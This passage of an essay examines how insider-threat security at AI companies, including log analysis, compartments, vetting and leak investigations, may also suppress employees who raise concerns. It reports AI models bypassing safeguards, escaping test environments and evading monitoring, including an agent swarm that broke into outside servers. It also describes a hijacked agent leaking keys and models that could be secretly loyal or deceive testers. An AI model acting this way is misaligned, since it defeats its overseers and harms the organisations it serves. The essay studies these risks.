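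### Measured false-alarm rates

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on the base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection, which is the mistake of trusting an alarm without considering how rare intrusions are. Recent tests give some idea of the false-alarm rates, but nearly all of them use invented companies.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested detectors on CERT, a widely used synthetic set of staff logs. Software that compared accounts with their own past behaviour found 89 per cent of the insiders but raised 291 false alarms a day. Combining several signals reduced the false alarms to between 1.5 and 5 a day, but the software then found only half of the insiders. A security team will be tempted to buy more data in the hope of finding most insiders with few false alarms.

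*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) used part of the same dataset and mistakenly described it as records from a real business. It counted 76,622 user-days, each covering one employee's activity on one day, and 966 of them (1.26 per cent) were malicious. The most precise method used only email, and 22.5 per cent of the user-days it flagged were malicious. This somewhat supports the view that email helps to find thieves, but the method missed many of them and the researchers advised against relying on email alone.

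Real thieves are much rarer than this. If one of 5,000 staff is a thief and is active on ten of the year's 250 working days, 0.0008 per cent of user-days are malicious. If a detector performed as well as the email method, only one in every 5,500 days it flagged would be malicious.

AI models that read the logs do better in some tests, but not reliably. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) gave two models 381 ordinary logs and four from insiders. Both models caught all four, but GPT-4o also raised false alarms on around 40 of the ordinary logs, slightly more than 10 per cent. In Flynt's simulation, most of the ten models escalated one of the 48 innocent employees, or 2.1 per cent, in a period before any wrongdoing began. Llama 3.3 70B escalated 39 of them, or 81 per cent. A rate of 2.1 per cent would mean 105 people in a staff of 5,000,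 though one person in 48 is too few to project from with confidence. All these models are now old, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes.

None of these tests included a group of employees who had taken nothing and were talking to a regulator, so the 30 per cent in the worked example is not based on any measurement. The closest case is Tasha, a simulated employee of Flynt's whom the benchmark labels "disgruntled". She writes passive-aggressive Slack messages, reads other departments' tickets and logs in at odd hours, but she doesn't send anything out of the company. All ten models classified her as suspicious or a likely threat, and the benchmark scored each of these results as a correct detection.

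Tasha is one invented person whose signals Flynt designed for software to find, so her case can't be used to estimate a percentage. It does show that researchers may count it as a success when a detector flags an unhappy employee who has stolen nothing. If a company's software uses the same categories, its published false-alarm rate will leave out many of the people this question is about. *I'm Sorry Dave* likewise lists leaking alongside espionage and fraud among the harms insiders do, and warns that many personnel security practices rest on limited evidence.

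Tone was also a better guide to unhappiness than to theft. Two of the ten models recognised the change in Tasha's messages but missed the change in the simulated thief's. A company that analyses its employees' moods might identify its critics much more reliably than its spies.

### AI and the cost of reading everything

Until recently, employees had some protection from monitoring because nobody had time to read everything they wrote. Suppose each of 5,000 people writes 5,000 words a day in messages, documents and code comments. At 250 words a minute, reading it all would take more than 200 full-time readers. Investigators therefore had to suspect someone, usually because of an alert or a tip, before reading that person's messages.

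An AI model can read the same text for under $170 a day, since the 25 million words come to roughly 33 million tokens and RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. An AI company also has its own models and chips, and much of the text may already be in one place. According to former employees cited in Palazzolo's *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, everyone at OpenAI, which then had 3,000 people, constantly discussed work on Slack.

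Uber has a live system with comparable costs that uses AI to review its employees' sessions with coding agents and other AI tools (Li, Hu et al., 2026, *ADR*). A cheap first check dismisses sessions that are clearly harmless, and a stronger model examines the rest against company policies, known attacks and the source code of the tools involved. This cost 2.4 cents per task on the team's benchmark. If live sessions cost the same, Uber could review all of its 10,000 or more daily sessions for about $240 a day.

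On that benchmark the system raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks and caught 28 of 42 attacks. In live use, however, human analysts judged 49 per cent of the alerts they received to be false and another 17 per cent to be real but harmless, mostly caused by Uber's own security testers. These alerts concern exposed passwords and misused tools, so they are little evidence of how well the system could judge an employee's loyalties. Alerts about exposed credentials alone soon exceeded what Uber's staff could review by hand, so the main limit is now people's capacity to judge what the system finds.

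AI companies are adopting the method for investigations too. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on the hiring of insider-threat specialists, mentions that Anthropic wants its investigators to use Claude to speed up cases. With such a tool, an investigator can ask in plain English which employees have recently become more critical of the company's safety work. The older software needed an analyst to turn that question into keywords, which is difficult because critics don't all use the same words.

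AI review could also help innocent employees. A model might clear up a false alarm without anyone reading the messages, and it might detect evidence that a tired analyst would miss. Flynt's simulation included an employee whose account a thief had hijacked. Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 correctly identified him as the victim, based on evidence that he had been working normally from his usual devices at the same time. The other eight models detected the same attack but identified him as the attacker. Whether AI review protects people therefore depends a good deal on the model, and on whether somebody checks its conclusion before the company acts.

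### Records of AI agents are also records of staff

Besides catching spies, AI companies have a second reason to keep detailed logs: their own models sometimes break rules. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed safeguards, escaped test environments or tried to get around monitoring. Some happened in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. To understand such an incident, an investigator needs to know what the agent did and what it had been asked to do.

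The second part is a record of a person, since Uber's system collects the employee's prompts as well as the agent's reasoning, the tools it used and the set-up of the machine. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads secret login keys and contacts a website after a user has asked it to summarise a work ticket. Without the user's prompt, an investigator couldn't tell whether the agent had been hijacked or was following instructions. A company that deleted the prompts to protect its staff would lose much of its ability to police its agents.

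The system had reached more than 7,200 machines. It removes passwords from the records where it can, and only security staff can read them. Uber's legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment. These precautions reduce the risk of casual snooping, but the prompts remain readable for 13 months.

An employee's prompts to an AI assistant can reveal more about them than almost anything else in the log. If someone opens a set of test results and then asks the assistant whether they contradict the company's public statements, or which agency handles such complaints, the prompts make the motive fairly clear, which the access record alone would not. Engineers who do most of their work through agents may leave a fairly complete record of their thinking, including ideas they dropped.

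Investigators have already used prompts of this kind as evidence in a criminal case. In *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, Gioino (2026) reported on the court papers about the recording device at OpenAI. The papers quote questions the accused engineer allegedly put to the company's internal productivity agent about six weeks earlier, asking which rooms hosted important meetings and where outside partners usually met. The allegations are unproven, but if they are true, the log helped to build a case against a spy. It is not publicly known whether the questions set off an alert when he asked them. Staff found the device behind a television.

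The pressure to keep such logs will probably increase. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what AI security needs most. Rules for managing and auditing what AI agents do ranked third in importance, and a framework for agents that includes continuous monitoring ranked tenth. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, since one of its researchers co-founded a company that sells agent-monitoring tools, but the safety case for monitoring agents is strong without this survey. To control its models, an AI company could therefore collect a searchable record of what its employees ask them, even if it dropped every plan to monitor those employees for theft.

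## Access limits and compartments

Access limits determine which files an employee can open. They can weaken dissent even at a company where nobody searches the logs of what employees opened, because employees can't object to something they never learn about. They are also among the better defences against theft, so removing them to protect internal critics would make model weights easier to steal.

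### What each limit stops

A compartment is a body of information open only to named people who need it for their work. When someone tries to open a file, the system checks a list of names and refuses anyone not on it. A spy who bribes one engineer, or takes over that engineer's account, gets only what that engineer could see. RAND prescribed a simple version from SL1, limiting employees to the permissions their role requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the central principle for securing the techniques behind a model, and tighten them at each level from the second to the fifth.

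Two-party authorisation requires two authorised people to approve an action before it goes ahead. If an engineer submits a change to the code that guards the weights, for example, the system won't accept it until a colleague has reviewed and approved it. A blackmailed employee or a hacker with one stolen account therefore can't open a path to the weights alone. A hacker who controls several employees' devices might propose and approve a change overnight, so RAND's SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours in which other people can notice it. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues also requires a custodian of the weights to take part in any approval that concerns the weights. It suggests splitting secret keys so that neither person can act alone. Two people who conspire can still defeat the rule, so the draft repeats official advice to consider rotating the duty. The rule can also restrain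 an executive, provided nobody can waive it.

Secure rooms and bans on personal devices prevent bulk copying. In an opinion piece on security at AI companies, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish describe the rooms that intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry use. Visitors hand over their phones and belongings, the walls block sound and radio signals, and staff regularly search for devices left behind. The SL5 draft adds pairs of interlocking doors so nobody can follow an authorised person in.

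These secure rooms work because weights are so large. At 3,000 characters a page, a terabyte would fill more than 300 million pages, so nobody could copy out a frontier model by hand. The rooms do much less to stop an employee from reporting that a model failed a safety test, because that is easy to remember. They do keep the employee from taking proof, such as a photograph of the test results. The employee's word alone may be enough for a regulator with the power to demand the records, but it is much less useful to a journalist.

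### How many people may reach the weights

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company drastically cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A spy could bribe, threaten or impersonate anyone with access, so a smaller group carries less risk. But researchers need to work with the model, and shutting most of them out may slow the company's progress.

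RAND's SL3 benchmark sets different caps for different kinds of access:

- Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits how much data comes out.
- Up to 50 people may work directly with the weights on an isolated network.
- Up to 20 people may make copies.

Only the last cap is close to what the stricter experts wanted. Each copy of the full weights also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

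RAND thought that better software could ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. With a suitable interface, a researcher can send inputs to a model, study the outputs and train it further without being able to read the weights. Many people could then use the model, but only a few would be able to steal the weights.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) judged security at frontier companies to be broadly equivalent to SL3, the level at which these caps first appear. The companies may not apply the same numbers.

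Cutting the number of people who can copy the weights from 200 to 20 has little effect on dissent, because the weights reveal almost nothing about what the executives have decided. Dissent is at greater risk if the company uses the same short list to decide who can see the project's documents and test results and attend its meetings.

### Fewer witnesses

Suppose each employee who knows about a harmful decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 2,000 people know, the chance that at least one of them reports it is about 86 per cent. If 12 people know, it is about 1 per cent. Raising that to 86 per cent would require each of the 12 to have a 15 per cent chance of reporting it, roughly 150 times the original figure.

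Security teams prefer small groups for the same reason. If each person instead had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selling the secret, cutting the group from 2,000 to 12 would reduce the risk of a sale by the same amount.

Real employees don't decide independently, and people in a small group may be more willing to speak because they have seen the evidence themselves and know that few others can report it. But the company's leaders often choose who joins the group and may prefer people who agree with them. A 150-fold increase in willingness seems implausible, so compartments probably make it less likely that anyone reports a harmful decision.

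Compartments also divide up evidence of wrongdoing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want stricter compartments partly to reduce the number of people with complete knowledge. But if an executive wanted a model to be secretly loyal to them, one team could prepare the training data, another could run the training and a third could test the result, and each team's work might look ordinary. An employee with a vague suspicion would normally ask a colleague on another team, but compartment rules forbid that conversation.

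Two-party authorisation helps a little, because at least two people must know about each action it covers. But the second person may see only a few lines of code and not know what they are for.

### Twelve suspects or two thousand

A small group also makes a leaker easier to identify. Suppose a newspaper publishes a fact about an unreleased model, and the company's leaders want to find the source. They have a list of everyone who knew the fact and some clues, such as the city where the source met the reporter. Each clue fits the source and, by chance, one in 20 of the other people on the list.

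| Evidence | Average number of suspects if 2,000 people knew | Average number of suspects if 12 people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Access list alone | 2,000 | 12 |
| List and one clue | 101 | 1.6 |
| List and two clues | 6 | 1.03 |
| List and three clues | 1.2 | 1.001 |

With 12 people on the list, a single clue has a 57 per cent chance of leaving the source as the only suspect. With 2,000, the same clue leaves about 100 innocent suspects on average, and it takes three clues to bring that average below one.

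The leaders may not need clues, because they could interview 12 people in a day at half an hour each. Interviewing 2,000 would take 1,000 hours. They could also move all 12 to other projects without investigating, which would be impossible with 2,000. Each of the 12 therefore has a reason to discourage the others from talking.

The list in the example is assumed to be complete, but real lists often won't be. If each of the 12 people on it had told two colleagues, 36 people would know. This makes the real source somewhat harder to identify, but the company may also punish an innocent person because their name was on the list.

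A source can reduce the risk by waiting until more people know, or by revealing only a vaguer version that is already widely known inside the company. Neither helps much with serious misconduct, because leaders have the most reason to restrict knowledge of it.

A company can't remove this effect without losing the security benefit. If one of its training techniques turns up at a rival, a list of 12 names helps the company find the spy in the same way.

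### Losing access but keeping the job

An AI researcher who can't use the company's models, code or computing power can do little work. A company can therefore punish a critic by withdrawing access without changing their salary or job title. Nobody outside sees a departure, and colleagues in other compartments may not notice the lost access.

Removing someone's access can look like ordinary security practice. At RAND's SL2, the security team frequently removes permissions that people no longer need. At SL3, permissions for sensitive work expire unless the company renews them, so a manager who wants to exclude somebody can let a permission lapse. It would be hard to object to the rule itself, since it also shuts out a thief who has taken over a forgotten account.

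The SL5 draft also lets a company suspend access when signs of risk appear, which may include persistent disgruntlement. The passage on suspension doesn't require the company to give the employee a reason or hear an appeal, though speed and secrecy make sense while investigators are checking whether someone is a spy. Thiergart and colleagues leave the criteria and safeguards for such decisions to a separate document, which may fill the gap.

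Under these rules, an employee who lost access for criticizing the company would probably struggle to prove it, though the rules are not evidence that any company has done this. The most useful evidence would be whether colleagues in the same job kept their access, but the employee usually can't see other people's permissions. A court or regulator that obtained the access records could make the comparison.

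Governments can also restrict who has access. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a report that US officials had considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. Industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026. Such a ban would have shut out many potential witnesses, regardless of what they thought of their employer.

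### Narrow access to weights, wide knowledge of the company

A company could let 20 people copy the weights while 2,000 know what the model was trained to do, how it performed in safety tests and where the company uses it. RAND's analysis supports this separation. Most work with a model doesn't require free access to its weights, and many more people need to know the model's architecture than need to read the weights. Hiding a decision to release a model that failed its tests from staff does almost nothing to protect the weights.

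The separation is hardest for interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model. RAND noted that popular software for this work gives its users full access to the weights, which the SL3 rules don't allow. In the SL5 draft, these researchers work in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the network that holds the weights. They can't write and run code interactively there, and every program must be tested and digitally signed before it runs. These limits make sense as protection against theft, but they could also slow the discovery of a hidden loyalty in a model. Interpretability researchers might be the people who discover one, and whoever signs their programs could delay an unwelcome investigation.

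Protecting the company's ideas can also limit what staff learn about its models, because a report on why a model deceives its testers may reveal how the company trained it. The company could give most staff a version that includes the finding and omits the training method, but somebody has to decide what to omit. At SL5, the draft puts every access point to the research network inside a shielded area, so the company would have to move reports regularly to its ordinary systems for most employees to know what is happening on that network.

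Secure rooms could also give more people access to the weights. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral leaked, apparently through an employee of another company that had been given the full weights. Volkov and colleagues worried that companies would respond by letting outside auditors use models only over the internet, which is not enough for a thorough audit. They proposed secure reading rooms where auditors could examine the weights but couldn't take them away. An outside auditor is an additional witness whom the company can't sack, although it may choose whom to invite. Volkov and colleagues didn't settle how much the rooms would slow the work, but mentioned possibilities from 20 per cent to a factor of ten.

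### How sensitivity labels could hide test results

The choice between narrow and wide knowledge depends largely on how a company labels its information. The SenL levels that the SL5 draft assigns to jobs come from a separate scheme, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework*, which the SL5 Task Force published in November 2025. luiscosio, a Hacker News user who reports having worked on the scheme, describes it as a system of labels for a company's assets, including weights, training data, evaluation sets (the questions and tasks that test a model), tools for AI agents and deployment settings. An asset's label determines who may use it, where it may run, what the company logs and whether a two-person rule applies. The levels can also apply to jobs, because a job's level depends on the access it involves.

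The scheme is still changing. In a working copy of a later revision, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* lists SenL as one of two options, alongside a partnership in which the government investigates staff. Under that revision, companies would also vet people in proportion to their unescorted access to Weight Enclaves. If the final standard keeps that wording, the strictest vetting may apply to fewer people than under the March draft, which requires SenL-5 for unescorted access to any shielded area.

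Evaluation sets matter most for dissent. A company has a good reason to restrict test questions, because leaked questions can end up in training data and spoil the test. That reason doesn't apply to the scores, but if they get the same access label as the questions, only the few people who can see the questions will learn that a model failed. Separate labels would avoid this. Requiring someone outside the project to approve any high label on test scores would also make it harder for leaders to bury a bad result.

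## Staff vetting and integrity testing

Access lists and compartments only help if someone can decide whom to trust, usually through vetting. A log mostly shows what employees do at work, while a vetting file can also cover their debts, relatives, friends and travel. Reviewers use the file to judge whether an employee is reliable. Two honest reviewers can disagree, so a dishonest decision is hard to prove.

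### From job application to loss of access

A company usually starts by checking an applicant's identity, criminal record and past jobs. The "Private SF-86" in the draft SL5 standard covers much more, although Thiergart and colleagues limit the company to sources that private employers can lawfully use. In California, an employer that orders a report from an outside investigator must describe the inquiry in writing, obtain the applicant's consent and let the applicant request a copy, according to Just Security. The applicant can point out mistakes, but the company still decides whether to hire them.

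Financial review looks for people whom a spy could bribe or blackmail. For the most sensitive jobs, Just Security suggests adapting SEAD-4, the federal guidelines for deciding who may hold a security clearance, and mentions financial vulnerability, foreign influence and foreign preference as factors. At their fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add social-media policies and reviews of what employees publish, and they acknowledge that these measures restrict employees' personal activities. Someone who checks a draft post for training secrets will also read any criticism of the company in it.

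The SL5 draft requires many employees to report foreign contacts. American arms-export rules suggest these could include regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their nationals, or business ties there. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, so such a rule could cover a researcher's weekly call to their parents. Just Security recommends only basic checks for most staff, with closer checks on the foreign contacts of anyone who uses unreleased models or tests them for biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber dangers. These employees are also the most likely to discover that a model is dangerous.

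Vetting continues after hiring. Under the SL5 draft, a new role or an event picked up by monitoring can trigger a new screening before the next one is due. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose random checks of desks and devices, and later compulsory holidays and job rotation. Holidays and rotation can expose irregularities while someone else does the employee's work. A compulsory holiday reveals almost nothing about an employee's opinions, and it could apply to executives too.

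The company can withdraw access at the end of the process. The SL5 draft also requires employees to re-sign their access agreements at least once a year and whenever the company changes the terms, so someone who refuses a new term can lose access without failing any check.

In this private system the company makes every decision, and the draft's personnel controls mention no appeal. Private vetting can include one. American nuclear regulations, which Nevo cites as a precedent for screening AI staff, require plant operators to tell people why they lost unescorted access and to offer an impartial internal review. Federal clearances have stronger protection on paper. Under Executive Order 12968 (1995), someone who loses a clearance normally receives written reasons, as far as national security permits, and can appeal to a panel. An agency head can deny any of these procedures to avoid revealing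 classified information.

### Integrity tests

An integrity test can be a questionnaire about honesty or a staged temptation, such as a stranger offering money for a document. RAND asked for occasional tests at SL4 but did not say which kind to use, who should see the results, or whether an employee could contest them. It also suggested that, from SL3, security teams stage attacks on their own staff to see who reports the attacks.

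Thieves are so rare that most people who fail an integrity questionnaire will probably be honest. Software that searches logs for signs of theft has the same weakness.

A staged recruitment attempt tests what people do, but a realistic one might have to imitate an activist, since a spy may pose as an ally of the target's cause. An employee could then fail just for agreeing to meet the tester to discuss their worries. RAND did not propose such a test, but one would follow from its warning about recruiters who pose as allies.

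Staged tests that deter thieves could also deter whistleblowers. An employee who knows that the company sends out impostors has good reason to distrust a real reporter, lawyer or safety evaluator.

### How well vetting stops recruited insiders

*I'm Sorry Dave* reports that most known insiders began to do harm only after joining their organisation, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Even perfect checks before hiring would therefore miss most of them. The true share of infiltrators may be higher, because well-trained ones are less likely to be discovered.

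RAND's 2024 estimates point the same way. They give the chance that a single attacker of each class would succeed against a single target.

| Method | Crime syndicate (OC3) | State agency, standard operation (OC4) | State agency, top-priority operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extorting an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting a spy hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
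| Using leverage over the organisation | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

Checks on applicants mainly guard against impostors, and getting an impostor hired is harder than bribing an employee for everyone except the strongest attackers. This comparison rests on informed guesses, but it suggests that a company should worry more about pressure on its existing staff than about impostors. That strengthens the case for repeating checks after hiring and for helping employees who get into debt or receive threats.

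It is much less certain whether repeated checks catch many recruited employees. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, two of the spies in RAND's references, spied for years while working at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and the FBI respectively, where staff hold clearances. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and nobody can count the spies whom vetting deterred from applying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call cleared staff an imperfect defence against planted agents and rely mainly on compartments to limit what one agent can take. Their experts overwhelmingly agreed that personnel security deserves investment, so they take the threat seriously, but their agreement doesn't show how well the checks work.

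Vetting files are also dangerous to keep. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that clearance investigators collect much of what a blackmailer would need. Chinese state hackers stole 22 million such records from the American government. An AI company that kept similar files on its whole staff would give foreign spies another target and its own executives easy access to the same material.

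### Loyalty, outside contacts and dissent

The SL5 draft shows some overlap between vetting and dissent because it covers disgruntlement as well as foreign contacts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also want employees to report relationships. These measures are aimed at spies, and their effect on critics is inferred from how the measures work.

*I'm Sorry Dave* lists benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency as parts of trustworthiness. It defines benign intentions partly as intending to act in the organisation's best interests. An employee who reports the company to a regulator may show great integrity, but an executive could easily conclude that the employee no longer has benign intentions towards the company. A reviewer who values loyalty over integrity would fail the whistleblower and could sincerely believe the process was fair.

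Requiring staff to report their contacts creates a different problem. A researcher at an American company who works with the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, is in contact with a foreign government. Talking to a reporter at a British newspaper might also count as a foreign contact. The researcher would then have to tell the company about the conversation or risk punishment for not reporting it, even if the conversation itself was lawful. A rule limited to foreign contacts would not cover talking to an American campaigner, but a broader rule on relationships might.

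No AI company is publicly known to have withdrawn a clearance from a critic. The nearest example may be the case of a dismissed OpenAI researcher who says he lost the company's trust by talking too much to outside safety organisations. If his account is right, OpenAI judged his reliability partly by his outside contacts, but the reports do not link this to a vetting programme.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a safeguard at their second level, before they introduce screening of new staff. They call for a way to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. An employee could use it to report that somebody had misused a vetting file, but it would be less useful for reporting concerns about a model's safety.

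### Vetting investors

At SL4, RAND also wanted companies to vet investors and others in positions of influence, to prevent them from pressing for weaker security. It suggested using federal guidelines on foreign ownership, control or influence to decide whom to vet.

Vetting investors matters because RAND estimates that a state agency is about as likely to succeed through leverage over the organisation as by getting a spy hired. A company that checked the finances of every junior engineer but not the source of a large investment would leave an equally promising route open. RAND did not say who should vet investors, but a chief executive who needs their money is a poor choice.

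### What Aschenbrenner asked for

*Lock Down the Labs* (2024), a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, called for much harsher controls than most companies had then considered. Aschenbrenner argued that a determined Chinese operation could defeat any private company's security, so protecting the most advanced AI would require government help. OpenAI had dismissed him as a researcher earlier that year over an alleged leak.

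The measures he listed include "extreme personnel vetting and security clearances", regular integrity testing, "constant monitoring" and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He did not explain the last phrase. Elsewhere in the chapter he warned that a Chinese laboratory could offer an American researcher $100 million, so he may have meant limits on changing jobs. All researchers would work in secure rooms. He also wanted to use the government's authority to vet employees intensively and to threaten them with prison for leaking secrets.

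Aschenbrenner presented this as an example of what security against state actors would involve, and admitted he was no expert on clearances. His proposal for protecting algorithmic insights was narrower. He thought that probably only dozens of people at a company needed the key details of any one breakthrough, and that the company could vet, isolate and closely monitor those people.

The threat of prison would matter most to dissenters. Employees who talk to a reporter about a dangerous model already risk being fired and sued. If the law treated what they disclosed as a national secret, they could also go to prison, and that threat would frighten them without any action by an executive.

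### Government help and a second veto

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships could include help with personnel vetting. The memorandum doesn't specify what the agencies would look for, who would make the final decision or whether an employee could appeal, and it creates no rights that an employee could enforce in court.

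Nevo had already proposed that two federal agencies design the screening, possibly with exceptions to employment law. Nevo also proposed faster clearances for key staff, so that companies could receive classified warnings about threats. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted also named vetting as a priority for public-private cooperation, but did not rank it among their ten most important priorities.

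Just Security describes how the government might help vet staff. It would keep its counterintelligence findings to itself and send the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override California's disclosure rules for a few sensitive jobs. The secrecy makes sense because a spy who saw the findings would learn what investigators knew, but it would also prevent an innocent employee from correcting a mistake in them. The federal appeal process might not apply, because the company would be refusing access to its own systems, not to classified information. The employee could therefore have fewer rights than under ordinary private vetting or a full government clearance.

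Requiring the government's approval as well as the company's for access to the weights would make it harder for a chief executive to let in an ally who had failed the checks. The executive could still exclude a critic who had passed, although the pass would help the critic a little, because the company would find it harder to call them a security risk. To protect critics properly, the rules would also have to require somebody independent to approve the removal of access, perhaps after a short emergency suspension.

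The government also has its own interests. The White House memorandum says no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, and it orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An employee who urges their company to refuse military work would be opposing the same government that might vet them. The memorandum bars the national security agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and it doesn't tell vetters to consider an employee's opinions.

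The US government has shown that it can block an AI company's staff from using its models without assessing each person individually. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company had to stop its foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Clearances have also been used for political retaliation. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had rejected claims that fraud decided the 2020 election. The order also suspended the clearances of staff at his employer, the security company SentinelOne. An AI company whose researchers needed federal clearances would have a strong reason to keep its outspoken employees quiet.

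## Leak investigations at AI companies

Logs and vetting files rarely harm employees until someone uses them in an investigation. The best-documented investigations at AI companies took place at OpenAI, which in 2024 and 2026 dismissed staff over suspected leaks. These cases come closest to testing whether weight security has helped a company act against its critics.

### How a suspicion becomes a case

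Job advertisements give a partial picture of the process. Huxiu summarised several that OpenAI and Anthropic had published by November 2026. OpenAI wanted a "senior global security investigator" who could run complicated cases alone for months and look for threats before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic's insider-risk investigator deals with technical alerts and handles each case from start to finish. So at both companies, a member of the security team can apparently start investigating an employee without a complaint from a manager.

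Leak investigations often begin without a suspect. If a newspaper publishes a company secret, the investigator must start with everyone who knew it, so the investigation tends to include many innocent people. If software flags an employee instead, the investigator already has a suspect and needs to find out what that person did.

The investigator then gathers evidence. OpenAI mentions logs, forensic examination of devices, access records, public sources and interviews. It expects candidates to know the central log system, data-loss prevention and behaviour analysis well, and to write their own complex searches. In a small security team, the same person may well look for both spies and journalists' sources.

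Anthropic tells its investigators to put "our people" first, ahead of data and infrastructure. Their job includes judging whether outsiders are targeting an employee, which could protect a researcher whom a foreign agent has approached. The same investigators hold "sensitive interviews" with employees and people connected to them. A researcher who has had an odd message from a stranger might hesitate to report it to someone who could later treat them as a suspect.

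OpenAI's investigator works with the personnel, legal and IT departments, and with the police if necessary. In most companies, the lawyers would advise on what the investigator may search, IT would supply the records and cut off access, and personnel staff would handle any dismissal. Huxiu's summary does not identify who makes the final decision or mention an independent reviewer. Job advertisements seldom include these details, so the omission is only weak evidence that the companies have no such reviewer. But if the investigator, the lawyers and the manager all answer to the same executives, nobody in the process is well placed to refuse those executives.

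The case files also need protection. As part of Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities, the security company Cathedral attacked the outside software that Anthropic uses for personnel, customer records and IT. Within 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agent had reached meeting notes, employees' pay and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said the test had reached only a limited number of systems and no weights or code. A spy with the same access might find out whom the company suspected.

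### Hiring investigators from the intelligence agencies

Anthropic and OpenAI have been recruiting counterintelligence staff quickly. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters published on 12 November, using data from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 9 people for this work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to that point. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026.

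These figures may count either hires or job openings. Ma calls them hires, but Huxiu uses a Chinese word that can mean either. They also cover more than leak investigations. One of the two main Anthropic jobs Huxiu describes is for an engineer who tracks foreign hacking groups and analyses their malware, which has little to do with monitoring colleagues. The figures are good evidence that the companies take espionage more seriously, but they don't show how many of the new staff investigate employees.

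In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000 a year. The more recent senior post requires eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, and pays a base salary of up to $500,000. Constantin adds that OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA. People with this background know how foreign intelligence agencies work, which few software engineers do. They may also be used to treating any unauthorised disclosure as a security breach, whatever the motive.

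Companies may have to do more of these investigations themselves. According to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, foreign spies are targeting American AI companies more often and more aggressively. The investigation also found that the Trump administration had disbanded a joint Justice and Commerce Department strike force against technology theft. Police generally need a judge's permission to search a suspect's phone, but an employer can ask to see an employee's phone, and an employee who refuses may lose their job.

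### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. METR is a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. METR's technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang, the third employee in the case, was a programme manager on the safety team.

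Korbak and Balesni also studied monitorability, how well people can check a model's reasoning by reading what it writes while working on a problem. On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder to see. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and set out to find the source.

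Later that month, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Free Press Journal reported this, citing an investigation by The Wall Street Journal. The team found that some of the three had been in touch with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, reportedly through self-deleting messages. It suspected them of giving him details of the company's model designs.

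According to Huxiu, the messages had already disappeared by the time the security team looked. If that is right, the investigators could see that two people had talked but perhaps not what they had said. Someone leaking a secret would have good reason to use disappearing messages, but so would someone who just wanted privacy, so using the setting doesn't by itself show that a person leaked anything.

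OpenAI dismissed all three around 1 October, when The Wall Street Journal first reported the story. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. A week later the researchers published an open letter, and each gave a separate account of the reason OpenAI had given them.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
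| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
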